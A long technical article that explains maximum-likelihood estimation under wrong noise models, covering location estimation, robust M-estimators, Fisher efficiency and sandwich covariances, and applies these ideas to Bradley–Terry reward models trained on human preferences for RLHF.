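# Maximum likelihood with the wrong noise model, and what it means for reward models trained on human preferences

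## Likelihood, noise and how a reward model is fitted

Maximum likelihood is a method for estimating an unknown quantity from data. It selects the candidate value that would have made the observed data most probable. Computing that probability requires a noise model (or error model), which is an assumed probability distribution for the deviations between the observations and the quantity being estimated.

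Developers of large language models use the method when they train on human judgements. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a single score, and then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace its modern form to two 2011 papers that proposed inferring an objective from qualitative feedback, such as preferences between pairs of behaviours, instead of numerical rewards. They consider the two-step design useful partly because the developer can train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and evaluate it on its own.

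The supervised step uses maximum likelihood and assumes that the noise in human choices is logistic, independent across labels, and equal in scale for everyone. Human choices may not meet these assumptions, and when they do not, the fitted rewards can differ from the ones the developer wanted, however many labels the developer buys.

### Estimating one number

The smallest example that shows all the machinery is the location model. Suppose somebody weighs an object $n$ times and gets readings

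$$y_i = m + \varepsilon_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n,$$

where $m$ is the true weight and the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from a distribution with density $f$. The likelihood is the joint density of the readings, viewed as a function of the unknown $m$:

$$L(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f(y_i - m).$$

Sums are easier to work with than products, so in practice one maximises the log-likelihood $\ell(m) = \sum_i \log f(y_i - m)$, which peaks at the same value of $m$ as the likelihood. Its derivative $\ell'(m)$ is the score, and in smooth problems the estimate is the value of $m$ at which the score equals zero.

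Now let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation $s$. The log-likelihood becomes

$$\ell(m) = -n \log\left(s\sqrt{2\pi}\right) - \frac{1}{2s^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - m)^2 .$$

Only the last term contains $m$, and it has a minus sign, so maximising the likelihood means minimising the sum of squared errors. Least squares is therefore maximum likelihood under Gaussian noise. The score, $\sum_i (y_i - m)/s^2$, is zero when $m$ equals the average of the readings. Under Laplace noise, whose density falls off as $e^{-|\varepsilon|/b}$ for some scale $b$, maximising the likelihood means minimising the sum of absolute errors, and the estimate is the median. For readings of 10, 11 and 18 grams, the Gaussian model gives 13 grams and the Laplace model gives 11. The two-gram difference comes entirely from the noise model.

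Fisher information measures how precisely the data determine the parameter. It is the variance of the score at the true value of $m$, and under mild conditions it also equals the expected downward curvature of the log-likelihood there. For Gaussian noise it is $n/s^2$, and its inverse, $s^2/n$, equals the variance of the average.

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the amount of data grows without limit. To see when maximum likelihood has this property, one needs the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log ratio of two distributions:

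$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$ measures how badly $q$ approximates $p$. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value, because it is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over $p$. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $s$ and means $m_0$ and $m$, it is $(m_0 - m)^2 / (2s^2)$.

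Let $p$ be the true distribution of a reading and $q_m$ the distribution that the model gives it at parameter $m$. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood $\ell(m)/n$ converges to $\mathbb{E}_p[\log q_m(y)]$, which equals $\mathbb{E}_p[\log p(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_m)$. The first term does not depend on $m$, so with enough data, maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the truth to the model. If only one value, $m_0$, gives the true distribution, the minimum is zero and lies at $m_0$, and under standard regularity conditions the estimate converges there. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter value gives the true distribution, the estimate usually still converges, but to the value that makes the KL divergence as small as the model allows.

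### From latent noise to a choice probability

Weighing produces a number with an error attached. Comparing two responses produces only a choice, so the noise has to enter one step earlier, in the valuations behind the choice. Economists and psychologists use a random-utility model for this. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$ and $y'$, the annotator's momentary valuations are

$$u = r(x,y) + \varepsilon, \qquad u' = r(x,y') + \varepsilon',$$

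and the annotator picks the response with the larger one. Here $r$ is the reward, the stable part of the valuation, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are the latent noise, the random part that nobody observes. Write $\Delta = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$ for the reward gap. The annotator prefers $y$ exactly when $\varepsilon' - \varepsilon < \Delta$, so

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = F(\Delta),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of $\varepsilon' - \varepsilon$. This $F$ is the link function: it turns a difference in reward into the probability of being preferred. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out, it increases with the gap and satisfies $F(t) = 1 - F(-t)$, so that swapping the two responses swaps their probabilities. Different noise distributions produce different links, and through them different training objectives.

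The usual choice for the noise is the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve best known as a model for the largest of many random values. Its cumulative distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Hold $\varepsilon$ fixed for a moment. Response $y$ wins if $\varepsilon'$ falls below $\Delta + \varepsilon$, which happens with probability $\exp(-e^{-\Delta} e^{-\varepsilon})$. Averaging over $\varepsilon$, whose density is $e^{-\varepsilon}\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})$, gives

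$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\left(-e^{-\Delta} e^{-\varepsilon}\right) e^{-\varepsilon} \exp\left(-e^{-\varepsilon}\right) d\varepsilon .$$

The substitution $z = e^{-\varepsilon}$ reduces this to a plain exponential integral:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \int_0^\infty e^{-z(1 + e^{-\Delta})}\, dz = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta).$$

The result is the logistic function $\sigma$, and the preference model with this link is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit Ernst Zermelo with introducing it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry with formalising it in 1952.

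If the latent noise terms $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are instead independent Gaussians with standard deviation $s$, their difference is Gaussian with standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, and the choice probability is $\Phi(\Delta / s\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Statisticians call this the probit link. The corresponding preference model is named after Louis Thurstone and Frederick Mosteller. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents it alongside the Gumbel case.

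The choice of link hardly matters for a single pair, because either curve can reproduce any observed percentage. It matters when gaps are added across pairs, especially when the preferences are strong. If annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, adding the two gaps gives A a 94.1% chance of beating C under the logistic link and 95.4% under the probit link. Few datasets could distinguish these predictions. But if both preferences are 99%, the predicted chance that C beats A is about 1 in 9,800 under the logistic link and roughly 1 in 600,000 under the probit link.

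The logistic is popular largely because it is convenient, since it gives the integral above a closed form. Fang and colleagues add a more principled reason. Among all ways of assigning pairwise probabilities with given average scores, Bradley–Terry has the greatest total entropy, which suggests that it plays a role for comparisons like that of the Gaussian for measurements. This makes it a sensible default, but it is not evidence about how annotators choose.

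### The reward-model loss

In Bradley and Terry's setting each competitor has its own strength parameter, as in a tennis ranking. A language model can write endlessly many responses, too many to list in a table of strengths, so developers replace the table with a function $r_\theta(x,y)$, a network with parameters $\theta$ that can score text it was not trained on. In the usual construction, described in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward From Preferences* (2026), developers take a language model already trained to follow instructions and add one linear layer that outputs a single number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that the standard method reads this number at the last token of the response, and that the labels may come from human annotators, a prompted language model, or both.

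Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the dataset, in which each entry holds a prompt $x$, the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$. The negative log-likelihood under Bradley–Terry is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

This is the loss that developers minimise. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. In ordinary logistic regression the input to $\sigma$ is a linear function of measured features, while here it is the difference between two outputs of the same network. In economics, the same formula is known as a binary logit model of choice (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

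The tools from the weighing example also apply here. For one comparison, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap is $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the fitted gap in favour of the response the annotator chose. The derivative is close to 0 when the network already predicts the label with confidence, so that label barely changes the network, and close to 1 when the label contradicts a confident prediction. The Fisher information of one comparison about the gap is $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. It peaks at 0.25 for evenly matched responses and drops to about 0.018 at a gap of 4, so a pair with a gap of 4 gives about one-fourteenth as much information about its gap as an evenly matched pair.

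The loss leaves two things about the reward undetermined. One is its zero point. Add any quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone to every reward, and it cancels:

$$\big[r(x,y^+) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y^-) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another, so Zhao warns against reading raw scores as absolute utilities.

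The other is the unit of reward. If the Gumbel noise has scale $\tau$ instead of 1, the choice probability becomes $\sigma(\Delta/\tau)$, and doubling both the gaps and $\tau$ leaves it unchanged. The loss sets $\tau = 1$ by convention, so rewards are measured in units of the noise scale. A gap of 1 means the annotator picks the better response 73% of the time.

### Assumptions behind the formula

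The derivation needed several premises that the finished loss no longer displays.

The first assumption is that the random part of people's valuations follows a Gumbel distribution, or another distribution for which the difference between two draws is logistic. Even if this holds for individuals, it can fail for the recorded labels once votes are combined. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects reduce several judgements of a pair to a single majority label. If each of five annotators independently prefers $y$ with probability 0.6, the majority prefers it with probability 0.68. The majority labels therefore follow a steeper curve than the logistic one that generated the individual votes.

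The model also uses a single scale $\tau$ for every annotator, prompt and response, so a tired annotator judging two proofs is given the same noise level as an expert judging two greetings. Zhao lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions and rater expertise among the influences on real labels, and there is no obvious reason for any of these to be constant across a dataset.

Writing the likelihood as a product with one factor per label assumes that the labels are independent. Fang and colleagues note that analysts usually assume independence conditional on which pairs were compared, and that this also requires the choice of pairs not to depend on the utilities. Developers often violate independence by asking annotators to rank several responses and then splitting the ranking into pairs. A ranking of three responses yields three pairs. Three independent choices could form a cycle, with A over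 B, B over C and C over A, but a ranking cannot, so the three labels constrain one another and contain less information than three separate judgements.

The last premise is that one reward function applies to all annotators. Halpern and colleagues point out that this treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common ground truth, and annotators as interchangeable. The likelihood cannot be used to determine whether such disagreement is noise. This premise is separate from the shared noise scale. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator a personal utility function but keeps one Gumbel scale for them all, and examines what happens when a developer fits a single reward to the pooled labels.

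Giving each response a single score also restricts the possible patterns of preference, whatever the link function. Fang and colleagues count $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities among $n$ items, but only $n-1$ free utilities in the Bradley–Terry model. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and 9 free utilities. The model cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as rock–paper–scissors.

In the weighing example, "non-Gaussian noise" meant that the errors in the readings did not follow a bell curve. A preference label takes one of two values, so it is never Gaussian, and its variance is fixed at $p(1-p)$ once its probability $p$ is known. For reward models, the phrase can instead refer to the latent noise or to recording errors. The standard model already assumes that the latent noise is non-Gaussian, so Gaussian valuations would make Bradley–Terry misspecified. Recording errors occur when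 the annotator prefers one response but the dataset shows the other, because of a slip of the mouse or a misread instruction. These errors happen after the choice, and the derivation above has no term for them.

### How the reward trains a policy

The fitted reward is a means to an end. The end is the policy, which is the language model being trained, seen as a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. Pushing it towards the highest scores without restraint would lead it into text unlike anything the annotators judged, where the scores are extrapolations. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage. In Zhao's notation, the policy maximises

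$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving. If the policy can be any distribution over the responses that the reference can produce, the best one has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

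with $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A short way to verify this is to put $\pi^*$ back into the objective, which for each prompt then reads $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The arbitrary constant per prompt has no effect here, because $Z(x)$ absorbs it, but errors in the reward gaps between responses enter through an exponential. With $\beta = 0.5$, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by about 7.4, and with $\beta = 0.1$ by about 22,000.

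Developers cannot enumerate all responses, so they approximate the optimum by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the network step by step. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead solves the closed form for the reward, substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. This removes the separate reward model but keeps the same likelihood and noise model.

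### Where developers use such rewards in 2026

Much of current reinforcement learning for language models uses no human comparisons. When a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics and coding problems, the check supplies the reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says RLHF was skipped because every prompt in the training set allowed an automatic correctness check, which removed the need for a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

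Learned rewards are still used where no such check exists, mainly in open-ended conversation. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning first on checkable tasks, then on software engineering, followed by a separate RLHF stage to improve instruction following and the quality of interaction. The successor model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), learns by imitating several specialist models. The specialist trained with RLHF supplied the training signal for 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second, which aimed partly to improve chat quality. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's paid crowd workers, but its brief account of training does not explain how those selections are used.

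Some developers use an existing reward model instead of collecting new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a post-training recipe that uses an openly available Bradley–Terry model for its reward and adds a length penalty. The paper calls the model's scores "unbounded and noisy" and cautions that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

A growing share of reward models are generative, meaning that they are language models that write out an assessment of the responses before giving a verdict. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) prefers them to Bradley–Terry models, arguing that they generalise better and give a policy fewer opportunities to exploit flaws in the reward. They are still trained on human comparisons. The Nano team used HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, and votes from a public chatbot arena to train its reward model to reproduce the recorded rankings and helpfulness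 scores. *RRC* (2026) trained both generative and conventional reward models on HelpSteer3's 40,500 labelled preferences. A generative model trained in this way does not minimise the logistic loss, so results about the Bradley–Terry likelihood do not automatically apply to it, but errors and disagreements in the labels affect both kinds of model.

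## What a non-Gaussian likelihood gains when it is right

Statisticians usually give up the Gaussian likelihood to get a more precise estimate from the same data. If the noise model they choose matches the true errors, maximum likelihood can reach the same precision as the average with far fewer observations, and under some kinds of noise with half as many. The reason is easier to see in the weighing example than in preference data, because an error in a weight can be tiny or enormous, while a preference label has only two possible values.

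### How each noise model weights an outlier

Setting the score $\ell'(m)$ to zero gives the estimating equation

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(y_i - m) = 0, \qquad \psi(t) = -\frac{f'(t)}{f(t)}.$$

The function $\psi$ measures how strongly a reading at distance $t$ from the candidate value $m$ pulls the estimate towards itself. The estimate is the value of $m$ at which the pulls from the two sides cancel.

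For Gaussian noise, $\psi(t) = t/s^2$, so the pull grows without limit as distance increases. For Laplace noise, $\psi(t) = \mathrm{sign}(t)/b$, so every reading pulls equally hard at any distance, and the pulls cancel at the median.

Logistic noise falls between the two. At unit scale its density is the derivative of $\sigma$, which gives $\psi(t) = 2\sigma(t) - 1$. This is nearly proportional to $t$ for small errors and levels off at $\pm 1$ for large ones. *On a new robust method of inference for general time series models* (Wang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) recommends the logistic likelihood for this reason and because its logarithm is smooth and strictly concave, which makes the maximum easy to find. In the paper's models, the logistic distribution describes errors in measured numbers, not differences in latent noise as in Bradley–Terry.

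The Student-t distribution is a bell curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian. Its degrees of freedom $v$ control how heavy they are, and as $v$ grows the curve approaches the Gaussian. At unit scale the density is proportional to $(1 + t^2/v)^{-(v+1)/2}$, so

$$\psi(t) = \frac{(v+1)\,t}{v + t^2}.$$

This pull peaks at $t = \sqrt{v}$ and then falls towards zero, so a reading far enough out has almost no effect. The table compares the four noise models at unit scale. The last two columns give the estimates from the readings 10, 11 and 18 grams, and from the same readings with 18 miscopied as 118.

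| Noise model | $\psi(1)$ | $\psi(3)$ | $\psi(10)$ | 10, 11, 18 | 10, 11, 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 3 | 10 | 13.0 | 46.3 |
| Logistic | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Laplace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Student-t, $v = 3$ | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 10.8 | 10.5 |

Under the Student-t model, the copying error brings the estimate closer to the two good readings, because the model gives 118 less weight than 18. But the log-likelihood can have several peaks, and a search may stop at the wrong one. Geyer (2013), in *5601 Notes*, fits the Cauchy distribution, the case $v = 1$, by starting the search from the sample median, which is already a good estimate.

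### Efficiency in numbers

Write $I$ for the Fisher information of a single reading. Geyer gives the central large-sample result: when the model is exactly correct, and under suitable conditions, the maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately normal with variance $1/(nI)$, and no other consistent, asymptotically normal estimator has a smaller one. The average has variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The relative efficiency of the average is the ratio of the two variances,

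$$e = \frac{1/(nI)}{\sigma^2/n} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 I}.$$

An efficiency of 0.5 means that the average needs twice as many readings to be equally precise.

For Laplace noise, $\psi^2$ equals $1/b^2$ everywhere, so $I = 1/b^2$. The variance is $2b^2$, so $e = 1/2$. The median therefore needs half as many samples as the mean, as Gupta, Lee and Price (2023) point out in *Finite-Sample Symmetric Mean Estimation with Fisher Information Rate*.

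The Student-t case takes a few more steps. Fisher information is the average of $\psi^2$:

$$I = (v+1)^2\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{t^2}{(v+t^2)^2}\right].$$

Let $B = t^2/(v+t^2)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The fraction inside the expectation equals $B(1-B)/v$. When $t$ has a Student-t distribution, $B$ has a beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $v/2$, for which the average of $B(1-B)$ is $v/\big((v+1)(v+3)\big)$. Substituting gives

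$$I = \frac{v+1}{v+3}.$$

The variance of the noise is $v/(v-2)$ when $v > 2$, so the efficiency of the average is

$$e = \frac{(v-2)(v+3)}{v(v+1)}.$$

This equals 0.5 at $v = 3$, 0.8 at $v = 5$ and 0.93 at $v = 9$. Fiorentini and Sentana (2003), in *The relative efficiency of pseudo maximum likelihood estimation and inference*, obtain the same formula for regression models of financial returns when the noise variance is constant. The Gaussian likelihood loses more efficiency when estimating the spread of the data. For parameters that describe how the variance changes over time, Fiorentini and Sentana find efficiencies of 0.4 at $v = 5$ and 0.83 at $v = 9$.

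Assuming Laplace noise when the noise is Gaussian also makes the estimate less precise. *Asymptotic Relative Efficiency* (Jordan and Mania, 2014) gives the large-sample variance of the median as $1/(4nf(0)^2)$ in the notation of the weighing example, where $f(0)$ is the height of the noise density at its centre. For Gaussian noise this height is $1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the variance is $\pi s^2/(2n)$ and the efficiency of the median is $2/\pi$, about 0.64. Using the median in effect discards about 36 of every 100 readings. The next table gives the efficiency of both estimates relative to maximum likelihood with the correct noise model.

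| True noise | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Student-t, $v = 9$ | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Logistic | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Student-t, $v = 5$ | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Student-t, $v = 3$ | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Laplace | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Cauchy | 0 | 0.81 |

The zero for Cauchy noise is exact, because the noise has infinite variance and the average of a million readings is as scattered as a single reading.

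The contrast is even larger when the noise has sharp limits. If the errors are uniform between $-1$ and 1, the midpoint between the smallest and largest reading is a maximum-likelihood estimate. Wang and Gao (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Adaptive Location Estimation via Multiscale Mid-Summaries*, note that the midpoint's error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the average's shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 readings, the midpoint is about 40 times as precise. Under Gaussian noise, however, the midpoint's error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, and with 10,000 readings it is roughly 20 times less precise than the average.

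Estimating the tail weight along with the location avoids some of these losses. Fiorentini and Sentana show that fitting a Student-t likelihood with unknown $v$ to Gaussian data loses no efficiency in large samples, because the fitted tails approach Gaussian ones. In about half of such samples, the fit is exactly Gaussian. Estimating $v$ addresses errors in the tail weight but not other errors, such as assuming symmetric noise when it is skewed.

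### Influence functions and gross errors

The efficiencies above treat the noise as a single smooth distribution. Real data often consist of good readings with a few blunders mixed in, and one would like to know how far each blunder moves the estimate. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, answers this with the influence curve, now usually called the influence function. Let $T(F)$ be the value that the estimator takes when the data have distribution $F$, and let $\delta_x$ be the distribution that puts all its probability on the single point $x$. Then

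$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\epsilon)F + \epsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\epsilon}.$$

Adding one reading at $x$ to $n$ others moves the estimate by roughly $\mathrm{IF}(x)/n$, where $\mathrm{IF}$ is the influence function. For a maximum-likelihood estimate, $\mathrm{IF}$ is a multiple of $\psi$, and the multiple is $1/I$ if the noise model is correct. For the mean, $\mathrm{IF}(x) = x - m$. For the median, it is $\pm 1/(2f(0))$, or about $\pm 1.25$ when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Adding a reading 10 standard deviations out to 100 good ones then shifts the mean by about 0.1 and the median by about 0.013. The large-sample variance of the estimate is the average squared influence divided by $n$, so the influence function determines both sensitivity to outliers and efficiency.

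John Tukey used this sensitivity in 1960 to argue against relying on the Gaussian model even when the data look Gaussian. In his example, a contaminated normal distribution, most readings have standard normal errors, but a small fraction $\epsilon$ have normal errors with three times the standard deviation. The variance of a single reading is then $1 + 8\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ it is 1.8, and Hampel reports that the efficiency of the mean drops to about 70%. Hampel also ranks the mean below the median at this $\epsilon$, but the variance formulas put both at about $1.80/n$. A 6% trimmed mean, which drops the highest 6% and lowest 6% of readings before averaging, stays above roughly 95% efficiency for every $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.1.

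Measures of spread are sensitive to much less contamination. Arthur Eddington recommended the mean absolute deviation, and Ronald Fisher replied that for normal data it is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation. Under Tukey's model, the mean absolute deviation becomes the more efficient of the two once $\epsilon$ passes 0.0018, a value Hampel credits to a correction by Peter Huber. Fewer than two wider readings per thousand are enough because the precision of the standard deviation depends on fourth powers of the errors, and tripling an error multiplies its fourth power by 81. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, write that the result surprised most statisticians at the time.

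Nobody could detect contamination this slight in a dataset of ordinary size. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, quotes Tukey's view that the practical concern is "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", since analysts will notice the gross kind. Larger errors do more damage. If the error in one reading in a hundred has ten times the standard deviation of the rest, the variance of the mean almost doubles, from $1/n$ to $1.99/n$, while the median's rises only from $1.57/n$ to $1.60/n$.

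Hampel collects figures on how common gross errors are and concludes that 5–10% of values are typically wrong. The figures are mostly informal, including a spot check of medical records that found 8–12% gross errors. Even careful measurements without obvious blunders had errors with heavier tails than the Gaussian. Harold Jeffreys analysed nine long series and found errors resembling a Student-t distribution with about 5 to 9 degrees of freedom, for which the mean is 80–93% efficient.

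Huber turned Tukey's example into a general method. Suppose that a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the errors are standard normal and the rest follow any symmetric distribution at all. Among these mixtures one is hardest to estimate from, in the sense that it has the least Fisher information. Its density is normal in the middle and falls off exponentially in the tails, like a Gaussian joined to a Laplace. Maximum likelihood for that density uses

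$$\psi(t) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } |t| \le k, \\ k\,\mathrm{sign}(t) & \text{if } |t| > k, \end{cases}$$

where $k$ depends on $\epsilon$. As Hampel explains, the variance of this estimator is even smaller under every other mixture in the set, so the hardest case gives a guarantee for all of them. At $k = 1.5$, which corresponds to $\epsilon$ of about 0.038, the variance never exceeds about $1.20/n$, and the efficiency under purely Gaussian noise is still 96%. The mean has no such upper limit. For the readings 10, 11 and 18, Huber's estimator with $k = 1.5$ gives 11.25 grams, and changing 18 to 118 makes no difference.

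This $\psi$ never decreases, so the corresponding loss is convex and a search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. According to *Optimal convex $M$-estimation via score matching* (2024), the most efficient convex loss for Cauchy noise has a similar shape. A loss can therefore provide most of the protection against outliers without an exact model of the tails.

Hampel illustrates the difference with a dataset from 1905 that William Gosset, writing as "Student", used to introduce the t-test. It records how much longer one drug extended sleep than another for ten patients. Nine of the differences lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, while the median is 1.30 and a variant of Huber's estimator gives 1.38. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 2.46 for the mean, and from 0.87 to 1.79 for a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest 20% of values.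 The second interval is about half as wide, though it is only approximate and the sample is small.

### The condition attached to the gain

Reaching the $1/(nI)$ variance depends on knowing the shape of the noise. Gupta and colleagues show why with an equal mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian that have different centres. A statistician who knows the shape also knows the distance between the centres, so locating the narrow component precisely also locates the whole distribution. Without that knowledge, the statistician must also estimate the wide component's centre, and that component's much larger variance dominates the error. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the gain is not available for noise of arbitrary unknown shape. But Charles Stone proved in 1975 that if the noise is symmetric about its mean, a statistician can reach the same precision in large samples without knowing its shape.

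A correct noise model guarantees the gain only in the limit of infinite data. Gupta, Price and colleagues (2022) stress in *Finite-Sample Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Location* that the $1/(nI)$ result does not hold for finite samples. Suppose one reading in 10,000 is exactly right and the rest have standard normal errors. The Fisher information is infinite, because two identical readings would reveal the true value. But 1,000 readings would probably all have normal errors, and their average would then be the best available estimate.

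If the assumed shape is wrong, the estimate may also converge to the wrong value. Fiorentini and Sentana describe anyone who models financial returns as facing a choice between a Student-t and a Gaussian likelihood. The Student-t likelihood will often give more precise estimates when the returns follow that distribution, but the estimates may be inconsistent when the returns do not. The Gaussian likelihood still gives consistent estimates of the returns' mean and variance when the noise is not Gaussian, provided the formulas for the mean and variance are correct.

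## What maximum likelihood converges to when the noise model is wrong

Statisticians call the limit of a misspecified maximum-likelihood estimate the pseudo-true value. Of the model's distributions, the one with this parameter value is closest to the true distribution in KL divergence, and is called the KL projection of the truth onto the model. Quasi-maximum likelihood means maximising a likelihood that is or may be misspecified.

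Suppose the errors in the weighing example are skewed, each being an exponential random variable with mean 1, minus 1. Most readings are a little low and a few are far too high, but the errors average zero. The Gaussian estimate converges to the true weight $m$. The Laplace estimate converges to the median of the readings, which is $m + \ln 2 - 1$, or about $m - 0.307$. The logistic estimate at unit scale converges to about $m - 0.079$, where the pulls $2\sigma(t) - 1$ from the residuals $t$ average zero. More readings only concentrate each estimate more tightly around its own limit. If the errors were symmetric around zero, all three limits would be $m$.

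White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, credits Huber and Robert Berk with first asking, independently, what the estimate converges to when the model is wrong. Huber's 1967 paper gave very general conditions under which it converges to a well-defined limit. White emphasised that this limit minimises the KL divergence. White also set out the consequences for inference, including that the estimate may or may not be consistent for a particular parameter of interest and that the standard likelihood-based tests are invalid. Shalizi, in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, thinks it "would be stupid" to assume that completely correct parametric models are common, while allowing that somebody may once have written one down.

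### The sandwich covariance

Write $p$ for the true distribution, $q_\theta$ for the model, $\theta^*$ for the pseudo-true value and $g(y,\theta) = \partial \log q_\theta(y)/\partial\theta$ for the score of one observation. Since $\theta^*$ maximises the expected log-likelihood, the score has average zero there: $\mathbb{E}_p[g(y,\theta^*)] = 0$. The estimate $\hat\theta$ makes the scores in the sample add up to zero. With a single parameter, a first-order expansion around $\theta^*$ gives

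$$0 = \sum_i g(y_i,\hat\theta) \approx \sum_i g(y_i,\theta^*) + (\hat\theta - \theta^*)\sum_i g'(y_i,\theta^*),$$

and therefore

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*) \approx \frac{\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i g(y_i,\theta^*)}{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g'(y_i,\theta^*)}.$$

By the central limit theorem the numerator becomes normal, with the variance of a single score. By the law of large numbers the denominator converges to a constant. With several parameters these two quantities are the matrices

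$$A = -\mathbb{E}_p\left[\frac{\partial^2 \log q_\theta(y)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\theta^\top}\right]_{\theta^*}, \qquad B = \mathbb{E}_p\left[g(y,\theta^*)\,g(y,\theta^*)^\top\right].$$

$A$ measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves at its peak, and $B$ how much the score varies from one observation to the next. The result is

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*) \to \mathcal{N}\left(0,\; A^{-1} B A^{-1}\right).$$

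The matrix $A^{-1}BA^{-1}$ is called the sandwich covariance because $B$ sits between two copies of $A^{-1}$. An analyst estimates $A$ by averaging the second derivatives over the data, and $B$ by averaging the squared scores, both evaluated at $\hat\theta$.

When the model is correct, $A$ and $B$ are the same matrix, the Fisher information, and the sandwich reduces to its inverse. To see why in the one-parameter case, differentiate the log-density twice:

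$$\frac{\partial^2 \log q_\theta}{\partial\theta^2} = \frac{q_\theta''}{q_\theta} - g^2.$$

The average of the first term on the right under $q_\theta$ is $\int q_\theta''\,dy$, which is zero because the density integrates to 1 for every $\theta$. Therefore $A = B$. Under a different distribution $p$, the average of the first term is $\int (p/q_\theta)\, q_\theta''\,dy$, which need not be zero.

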